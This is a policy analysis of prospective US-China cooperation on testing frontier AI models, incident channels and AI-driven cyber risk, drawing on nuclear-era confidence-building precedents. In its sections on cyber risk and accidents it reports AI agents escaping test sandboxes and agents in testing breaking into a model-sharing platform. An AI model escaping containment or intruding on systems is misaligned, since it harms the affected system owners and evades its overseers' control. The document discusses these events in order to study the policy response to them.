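# Prospects for US-China cooperation on evaluating frontier AI models and managing cyber risks

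## What would the two countries cooperate on?

The US-China cooperation now under discussion is limited to common methods for testing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, warnings about dangerous failures, and joint responses to cyberattacks. The two countries lead the world in AI, and they hack each other's networks. In 2026 their governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published few details of either.

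Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of what makes them useful also makes them risky. For example, a model that can analyze code well enough to repair a program can often be used to break into one. How the developer releases a model partly determines who can use that skill. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can choose its customers and cut off their access. If it releases an open-weight model instead, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, and the company cannot take them back.

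### From shared tests to shared investigations

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, both governments might want to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. Under a shared evaluation standard, American and Chinese testers would agree on the practice network, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and what counts as success. Each side would then test its own models at home, without having to share the models or their scores. Each government would reveal only its testing method. That is a small disclosure, although the other side could learn something from a good hacking test about how its designers would attack.

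Risk communication would mean one government warning the other of a danger it has found. A Chinese laboratory might discover that one of its models can get out of its test environment through a flaw in software that American laboratories also use. Beijing would then tell Washington before the same thing happened in an American laboratory. Such a warning is more sensitive to share than a test method, because the sender admits a failure and hints at what the model can do.

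A shared definition of an AI incident would also help the two governments decide which events deserve a warning. As a working definition, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, through misuse, failure or unintended action. The two governments have published no agreed definition, and the question is unsettled even within the United States. At a roundtable on 27 April, participants from finance and technology asked for more clarity on which incidents to report, according to the U.S. Treasury's readout, *AI Innovation Series* (2026). They also suggested that regulators take a non-punitive approach so that reports arrive on time. A government deciding whether to admit a failure to its chief rival has the same fear of the consequences, and it has more to lose than a company reporting to its regulator.

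Coordinating on cyber incidents would go further than the other forms of cooperation. If a criminal gang used an AI model to attack payment systems in Shanghai and New York on the same night, investigators in both countries would compare records, trace the gang's servers and shut them down. To do that, each government would have to show the other what happened inside its own networks and which defences failed. It might also have to explain how it worked out who was responsible. Here the interests of police and intelligence agencies conflict, because the best American evidence about a gang in China might come from access to Chinese networks that Beijing does not know about.

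Sharing test methods usually reveals the least, sharing warnings reveals more, and joint investigation reveals the most. But a one-line warning can reveal less than a full set of test problems with solutions.

Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, proposed a similar package shortly before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), he suggests nonbinding safety guidelines for frontier models, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. Besides common tests, the guidelines would cover how models should behave and what help they should refuse. The shared information could include examples of prompts and outputs, suspected objectives, and the type of attacker. Chan argues that none of this requires broad trust. That seems right for test methods but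 less plausible for a live investigation, where each side must decide whether to trust the other's evidence.

Under all of these proposals, both countries could go on building whatever AI they like. A treaty limiting AI development would restrict something, perhaps the size of training runs or the military uses of a model, and it would need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. Warnings and hotlines are confidence-building measures, an older and more modest kind of arrangement that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting weapons or technology. Common tests are closer to technical standard-setting, though they could serve the same purpose.

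The modesty reflects what the governments want. Chan thinks neither is likely to accept binding limits on its own military capabilities. During the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered it vital for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and doubted that there would be any talks with China on AI if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

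### Why cyber risk came first

Hacking became the most pressing topic for cooperation in April 2026. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose frontier model unusually skilled at computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, an exploit is a working method of using it, and a patch is the repair. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about and so have had no chance to patch.

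*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. The Anthropic team put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote up what it found with a demonstration attack. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out trivial findings.

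Mythos Preview used this method to find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The larger improvement was in turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model for an attack in the evening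 and have a working one the next morning.

The model's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. This may matter more for relations with China than any of the numbers, because it suggests that a laboratory in either country could develop a model with similar abilities just by improving its models' coding. Other American developers were already close. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

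Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. No Chinese company was among the launch partners, and Anthropic presented the model as one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Since October 2026, qualified security professionals have been able to apply for access to a later version.

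Washington responded through the Treasury, which helps explain why a finance ministry prepared the AI agenda for a summit with China. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure banks knew of the danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money, according to Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026). By mid-May, Lawder reported, the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their systems, and planned to do the same with smaller ones. The department now houses Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that uses AI to find, rank and patch flaws in government, industry and critical infrastructure, according to The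 Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Finding flaws has turned out to be much faster than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of what its models, Mythos Preview among them, have found in open-source software, the freely available code on which much commercial software also depends. The count on 2 November 2026 was as follows:

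| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that the projects' maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one reported flaw in eight. This count excludes most of the flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own products. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after one month. Some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

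These are a company's figures about its own product, and outsiders have criticized them. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's published ledger after five months and found many discrepancies, though it agreed that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates.

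Better evidence comes from people whose software has been scanned. In *Myths in R2Land*, a programmer who writes as pancake (2026) describes submitting radare2, a tool for analysing software, to Anthropic's scanner and receiving 372 reports in one email two weeks later. The programmer, who maintains more than a million lines of code largely alone and as a hobby, spotted no false positives. According to Anthropic's May update, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. If Schneier is right that other models are just as good at finding flaws, the case for talking to China is stronger, because no single company could control the skill.

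*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects figures showing that the total number of published software flaws has also risen, from 48,150 in all of 2025 to 100,222 in 2026 by 13 November. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI-assisted searching, though VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of the flaws. Part of the rise is due to more organisations being able to issue the identifiers that these totals count, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard.

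Attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, and Cornelißen notes that this share has held steady. At a steady share, if the number of published flaws doubles, so does the number attackers use. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures showing that exploitation has risen by almost 100 per cent. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google also found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a remote computer.

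The two countries share this problem because they use much of the same software. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and Anthropic's list of flaws covers Linux, the web server nginx, the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library OpenSSL, all of which anyone in either country can download. Fixing a flaw also carries a risk, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits before users had widely installed the fix. If a hospital in Chengdu is slow to update, a patch written in California could expose it to an attacker in a third country.

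### Four sources of danger

The same network failure may reflect quite different problems, and what the United States and China can usefully tell each other depends on which problem it is.

One possibility is a deliberate state attack, in which a government orders its hackers to steal secrets or disable infrastructure. Anthropic's Glasswing announcement names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sponsors of such attacks, and the United States hacks Chinese networks too. Cooperation can do little about these attacks, since a government will not help trace its own operation.

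Preventing misuse by non-state actors is a more promising area for cooperation. These are criminals, terrorists and other groups acting without a government's direction, and they could use an AI model against either country. Bessent said in May that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep these groups from exploiting the most powerful models. One country cannot manage this alone because, as Chan points out, attackers can choose the least restrictive model from either country.

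Cooperation could also cover accidents, including unintended actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking steps on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers are working on the problem, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less prone than before to escape its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Escapes are still possible, though, and an agent's owner may learn of one later than the victim does.

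The remaining danger is that one government mistakes an accident or a runaway AI agent for a deliberate act by the other. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes system failures within about a week in November 2026 at Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US federal agencies responsible for air traffic control and signals intelligence. The rush to install patches probably caused them. If they had happened during a crisis over Taiwan, an American official could easily have mistaken them for a Chinese attack. China could make a similar mistake if it found a runaway American agent inside a ministry's network. This would look very much like espionage, and Washington might not yet know that the agent was there.

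## What have they agreed so far?

In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a direct line, which might keep such a mistake from growing into a crisis, but they have published only a few sentences about it. They have released no jointly signed bilateral document on AI. Each has published its own fact sheets and readouts (government summaries of meetings) describing what the leaders agreed, and officials have added more in speeches and interviews. A point in both governments' texts is firmer than one that a single official has described, because both governments have publicly committed to it.

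### Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in California six months earlier. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries.

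The delegations had come to discuss different issues. The Americans explained their approach to AI safety and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Both governments later called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

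When Foreign Minister Wang Yi met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that August, the two countries still planned to hold a second round of talks, according to Beijing. The second round never took place, and no official explanation settles why. Three reasons seem most likely. American officials were reportedly disappointed that diplomats led the Chinese side, because they had hoped for technical experts. Beijing had little to gain from discussing safety while Washington was restricting its supply of chips. By the autumn, the United States was choosing a new president.

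Biden and Xi went further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' readouts, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and for prudence in developing military AI. The nuclear commitment covers only the decision itself, so either country can still use AI to spot incoming missiles, pick targets or advise the person who decides. The leaders also provided no means of verification. But because the two readouts match, this is the clearest limit on AI that both governments have published.

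### From Beijing to New York

The subject came up again under President Trump, at the Beijing summit of May 2026. China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Washington did not at first issue a matching statement, so the American account came from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC during the summit about the protocol of best practices. "We're going to put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values on this," he said, according to Lawder, and then roll them out to the world. He was describing the export of an American standard, which Beijing had no obvious reason to accept. He may have been speaking mainly to Americans who disliked the idea of talking to China.

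Bessent kept up the competitive tone over the summer. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By 16 September he was also willing to discuss "shared risks" with Beijing at talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). The two positions are compatible, since he had argued all year that the American lead made talks possible, but they suggest he would trade little for an agreement.

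US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI on 20 September during weekend talks in New York, where they were preparing for Xi's state visit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, described the negotiations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

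The 2026 talks were presented as a new process, not as a second round of the Geneva talks. Diplomats and security officials had run the 2024 talks, but officials who worked mainly on tariffs ran the new ones. This has a practical advantage, because the trade negotiators already met often and had reached deals, while the Geneva group met once. But it also makes cooperation on AI safety depend on the trade truce. A dispute over soybeans or rare earths could lead either government to cancel a meeting about runaway AI agents. Trade officials also don't test AI models themselves, so any exchange on testing would depend on other agencies.

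Bessent led the American side and, as Axios reported at the end of that week, concentrated on creating the incident channel. On 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, Trump announced that Bessent would stay at the Treasury rather than become his AI czar, and that someone else would be his AI adviser, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Trump did not say whether the adviser would take over the talks with China, so it is uncertain how long Bessent will lead them.

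### The September text

On 24 September, the second day of Xi's three-day visit to Washington, Trump played down the prospect of any agreement to restrain AI. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said, adding that this was China's position too (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026, relaying a Bloomberg report). But at the White House that same day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (*'Under human control'*, The Business Times, 2026), so Trump was at best simplifying China's position. Meanwhile, his own officials were discussing the guardrails he rejected in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

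The White House published the result late on Friday, 25 September, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its version on Saturday. Both AI passages are short enough to compare item by item, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces them together.

| Item | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
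| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for SI incidents | Agreement to establish one for AI incidents |

Apart from the name of the technology, the passages are nearly identical. Two governments summarizing a conversation separately would not write the same sentences, so negotiators almost certainly agreed on the wording and each government then made its own edits. This is good evidence of a real but limited agreement. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that both governments count New York as the first.

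The most visible difference is over the term "super intelligence". According to the White House, the two countries agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text contains no such agreement and refers to AI throughout. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because, in his view, "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Four days after the visit, he signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

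The wording could matter because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, an "SI incident" would not include an ordinary model shutting down a hospital's network, and no incident would qualify for the channel for now. The parallel Chinese wording makes this reading hard to defend, because Beijing plainly agreed to a channel for AI incidents. Still, the officials who write the procedures should define the term.

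Besides differing over "by" and "in" November, the two governments may have had different meetings in mind. *Urgent* (2026), the English announcement of the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to the next "round" of the dialogue, which suggests a meeting of officials. The South Korean agency Yonhap took the American phrase to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If Yonhap was right, Washington could count a few minutes of conversation between Trump and Xi as the exchange it had promised.

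Neither text covers model testing, attacks by criminals or joint investigation of cyber incidents. Of the forms of cooperation under discussion, the September agreement includes only warnings, and it omits the main terms for those. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The agreements also leave a gap around military AI systems. Separately from the AI passage, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese release in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). If an AI-controlled drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, either the AI arrangement or the memorandum might apply, and the published texts don't include a rule for choosing between them.

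In the same release, the two governments reported only plans for AI, but their cooperation on illegal drugs was more developed. They had jointly solved several drug cases and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts there valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That also seems a fair judgement of the AI agreement, which gave officials permission to start building cooperation.

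### Bessent's account of what comes next

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. They would also have a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their models.

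The part about testing was new, as neither government had put it in the September text. Bessent presented it as an expectation, saying "We also expect to exchange best practices", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For the alert channel, by contrast, he cited an existing agreement. An expectation that one party announces a week before a summit is a negotiating aim, and it may or may not reflect what Chinese officials have said in private.

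The proposal was nonetheless a change from May, when Bessent had wanted to write American practices and spread them around the world. He was now proposing an exchange, in which China would presumably have something to teach. The reference to testing before release was also well chosen, because such testing matters most for open-weight models.

Bessent described the channel more narrowly than the September text does, saying a country would report serious incidents involving its own models. This fits a laboratory accident, where the model's owner knows what went wrong. It fits less well when an AI agent is attacking a bank in Shanghai and nobody yet knows whose model it uses. The September text refers more broadly to AI incidents, so it would allow a warning in that case. Bessent may have been simplifying for a gala dinner, but the difference will come up again when officials decide how the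 channel should work.

The dialogue also seems to have been at an early stage. Bessent said the United States had begun it at Trump's direction. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported for Xinhua that the two countries were "currently establishing" it. Their article includes Bessent's remarks on shared risks and misunderstandings but doesn't mention the exchange of testing practices, the most concrete item on the American list. The omission proves little, because the article is a short report of a dinner.

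Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. He also expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific. Earlier that day, Trump had told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed very careful management. He said the United States would nevertheless oppose "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to the White House pool reports quoted in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

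Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI, possibly because somebody misheard him. The pool reports have "robust", while Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language article *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist". If he said "robust", he was against strict rules of any kind, including American ones. If he said "globalist", he was against rules from international bodies but left himself free to regulate at home or make a deal with Xi. Both versions rule out a treaty limiting AI, but would still allow an incident channel, which restricts nobody's models.

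Trump sounded more cooperative after meeting Xi. He said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo is a news aggregator and not the best source for his exact words. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives the phrase as "joint guardrails". Trump gave no details in either account, and the leaders did not discuss what superintelligence means, according to BigGo.

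Trump may be using the word "guardrails" loosely rather than reversing what he said in September. The word covers both rules that bind American companies and understandings between governments, and he could consistently reject the rules while accepting some understandings. Until somebody writes the guardrails down, nobody can tell whether either country is keeping to them.

China's readout is more specific about Xi's position than about any agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The remarks it attributes to Trump are about the general relationship and Taiwan, but not AI. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic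 stability, and that plan might eventually include AI.

Xi endorsed human control of AI without calling for slower development. At the same APEC summit, he described AI and the digital economy as engines of growth and urged other governments to use AI to upgrade their industries. China also promotes its open-weight models abroad. Almost any government could endorse human control in the abstract, and Xi has not had to say which systems would not meet that standard. In public, he and Trump differ more in tone than in substance. Xi talks about safety and Trump about freedom from regulation, but both want their countries to build and sell as much AI as possible.

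A day later, Bessent, back from China, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length, and his wording varies in scope. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

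A rule about any military decision would cover a missile-defence system that has seconds to react, or a drone that picks its own target after losing contact with its operator. A rule about launching major operations would cover neither, and would amount to little more than a promise not to let a computer start a war. Much would also depend on what "involved" means. An officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in each strike but does not necessarily control it.

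If the understanding is real, it extends the Lima commitment well beyond nuclear weapons. But the only evidence for it is an interview with one official, Bessent. Xinhua's readout doesn't mention military AI, and Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent was in Shenzhen and had little reason to invent it, so the presidents probably did discuss the subject and find that they agreed. That is still much weaker than a written agreement that Chinese military commanders would have to follow.

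In the same interview, Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Days before the summit, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries.

### The November round and Miami

Neither government has published a record of a separate round of the dialogue in November, and no date, list of participants or agenda had appeared by early December. China's readout from Shenzhen does not mention one. Nor did Bessent, the natural choice to lead the American side, when he described the trip's achievements to CNBC. Officials may have met quietly on the margins of the summit, or Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If the next round was due in November, as the Chinese wording had it, the two governments appear to have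 missed their first deadline.

A missed date would not end the dialogue, since two months is a short time for two governments that distrust each other to assemble experts. But the Geneva talks also drew friendly descriptions and led to no second meeting. A second round that both sides attended on a set date would have been the simplest evidence that this dialogue is different.

The next opportunity is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. The known agenda items concern trade. The presidents still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce, which expires in January. Neither government has announced an AI session or a date for opening the incident channel.

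Trade could easily crowd AI off the agenda. It could also do more lasting damage to the AI talks, because the commerce ministry has placed them inside the trade mechanism. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the unfinished tariff deal, the new chip restrictions and changing politics in Washington as tests of the whole détente. If the truce collapsed, AI officials would lose their place in a busy calendar of meetings and need a new reason to meet. So far, the two sides have agreed on only a few sentences of text about AI.

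| Subject | In both governments' texts | Described by one side only | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in or by November 2026 | Exchange of practices for testing models before release (Bessent) | Participants, frequency, and whether the November round took place |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one | Prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models (Bessent) | Definition of an incident, contents of an alert, operators and opening date |
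| Military AI | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Human involvement in major military actions (Bessent) | Which decisions count, what involvement means, and any verification |
| Wider AI safety | No specific rules | "Guardrails" (Trump); coordination to keep AI under human control (Xi) | What either would require of governments or companies |

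## What do nuclear and military agreements teach?

The hotline between Washington and Moscow also began as a short text, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1963. Over the next 25 years they added safety rules for warships, a pair of permanent message centres and joint measurements of nuclear tests. They were aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other at the time, and none of these measures removed any. The United States and China have copied several of the measures since 1998, with poorer results.

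### A line between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to encode, send and translate. Both governments had proposed better communications before the crisis, but the Soviet Union would not separate its proposal from a plan for general disarmament, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. After the crisis, the two governments agreed to a hotline on its own. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

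The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text rather than voice, over a teletype circuit with a radio link as backup. Text gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of mishearing. Each government had to keep the line running on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. According to a declassified procedure from the National Security Archive (1977), a duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre checked with the White House that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it, then sent it to Moscow in English. This could take as little as five minutes.

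President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, which Moscow might otherwise have misread. The two governments used it again during the 1973 war and still came close to a direct confrontation. They could use it to correct a misunderstanding, but not to stop a deliberate threat. The hotline lasted partly because the governments saved it for emergencies and kept improving it, first with satellite circuits and later with fax machines that could send maps.

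A hotline between leaders helps only if the leader using it knows what has happened. President Johnson knew where his ships were going, but a president might be among the last to learn about a runaway AI agent.

### Rules for warships

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other for much of the 1960s, and some ships collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ships could still conduct surveillance if they kept a safe distance.

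The negotiators of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to naval staffs, who kept the discussion practical and away from politics. Officers from the two navies then met regularly to review recent incidents, and they continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had frozen many other contacts. The historian David Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, noted that nobody seemed to be celebrating the agreement's anniversary and thought this might not be a bad thing, and an agreement about seamanship probably does work better with little publicity.

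These rules worked because both crews saw the same near miss and either crew could have died in it. Few AI incidents are like that, since the victim may not know an AI agent was involved. The navies' way of working may be easier to copy than their rules. Naval officers negotiated the 1972 agreement, whereas trade negotiators began the AI talks of 2026. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for companies.

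### Permanent message centres

Scares in the autumn of 1983 showed how a nuclear war might start by mistake. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to raise the alarm. In November Moscow misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a real strike and increased its readiness. The American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner were already calling for centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident.

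Nunn and Warner wanted the nuclear risk reduction centres to help manage crises and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Americans had proposed several wider roles and that the Soviet delegation insisted on a narrow one, although some American commentators later suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing the centres' role. The two governments signed the agreement in September 1987, and the centres opened the following April in the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow.

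The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* sets out the terms for the centres. They exchange notices that other agreements require, beginning with notices of ballistic missile launches. The two governments must agree on the scope and format of each kind of message, and either may send additional messages as a gesture of good will. Representatives of the centres meet at least once a year, and a government that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. The State Department's commentary explicitly rules out a role for the centres in crisis management.

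The fixed formats let staff send messages without drafting a diplomatic note or asking a minister to approve the wording. When an inspection team was about to land or a missile was about to leave its base, staff filled in the matching form. Officials agreed on more than three dozen formats for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such messages as, in effect, authorized in advance.

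The American centre began with 17 staff, who covered every hour of the day, with Russian speakers on each shift. Operators still test the Moscow line every two hours by contacting a person at the other end. According to TIME, the centre has two backup facilities, and its messages to Russia travel by both satellite and undersea cable. The line mostly carries routine paperwork, and each government knows from this routine use that the equipment works and that somebody at the other end will read its messages.

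The centres seem to have been useful on 11 September 2001, when the United States put its forces on higher alert after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia", although no treaty required this.

The other episode is a failure from 1995. Norwegian scientists launched a weather research rocket after notifying the Russian foreign ministry in good time, but the notice never reached the defence ministry or the crews watching for missiles. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the message would have arrived if it had gone through the Russian centre, which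 seems likely, since the centre was inside the defence ministry.

Rose Gottemoeller and Daniil Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence of whether the nuclear risk reduction centres have prevented a war. Gottemoeller is not a neutral judge of arms control, since she was the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. She and Zhukov have better evidence that the two countries keep using the channel when relations are hostile. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American centre sent 1,182 New START notices and received 891, more of each than in 2021. After Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the United States voluntarily kept sending notices until June, and both countries continued to notify each other of missile launches.

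New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the US or Russian nuclear arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The agreement on the centres has no expiry date. But the centres are an imperfect precedent for AI, because they had treaties to support from the day they opened and the AI incident channel has none.

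### Measuring without giving away the design

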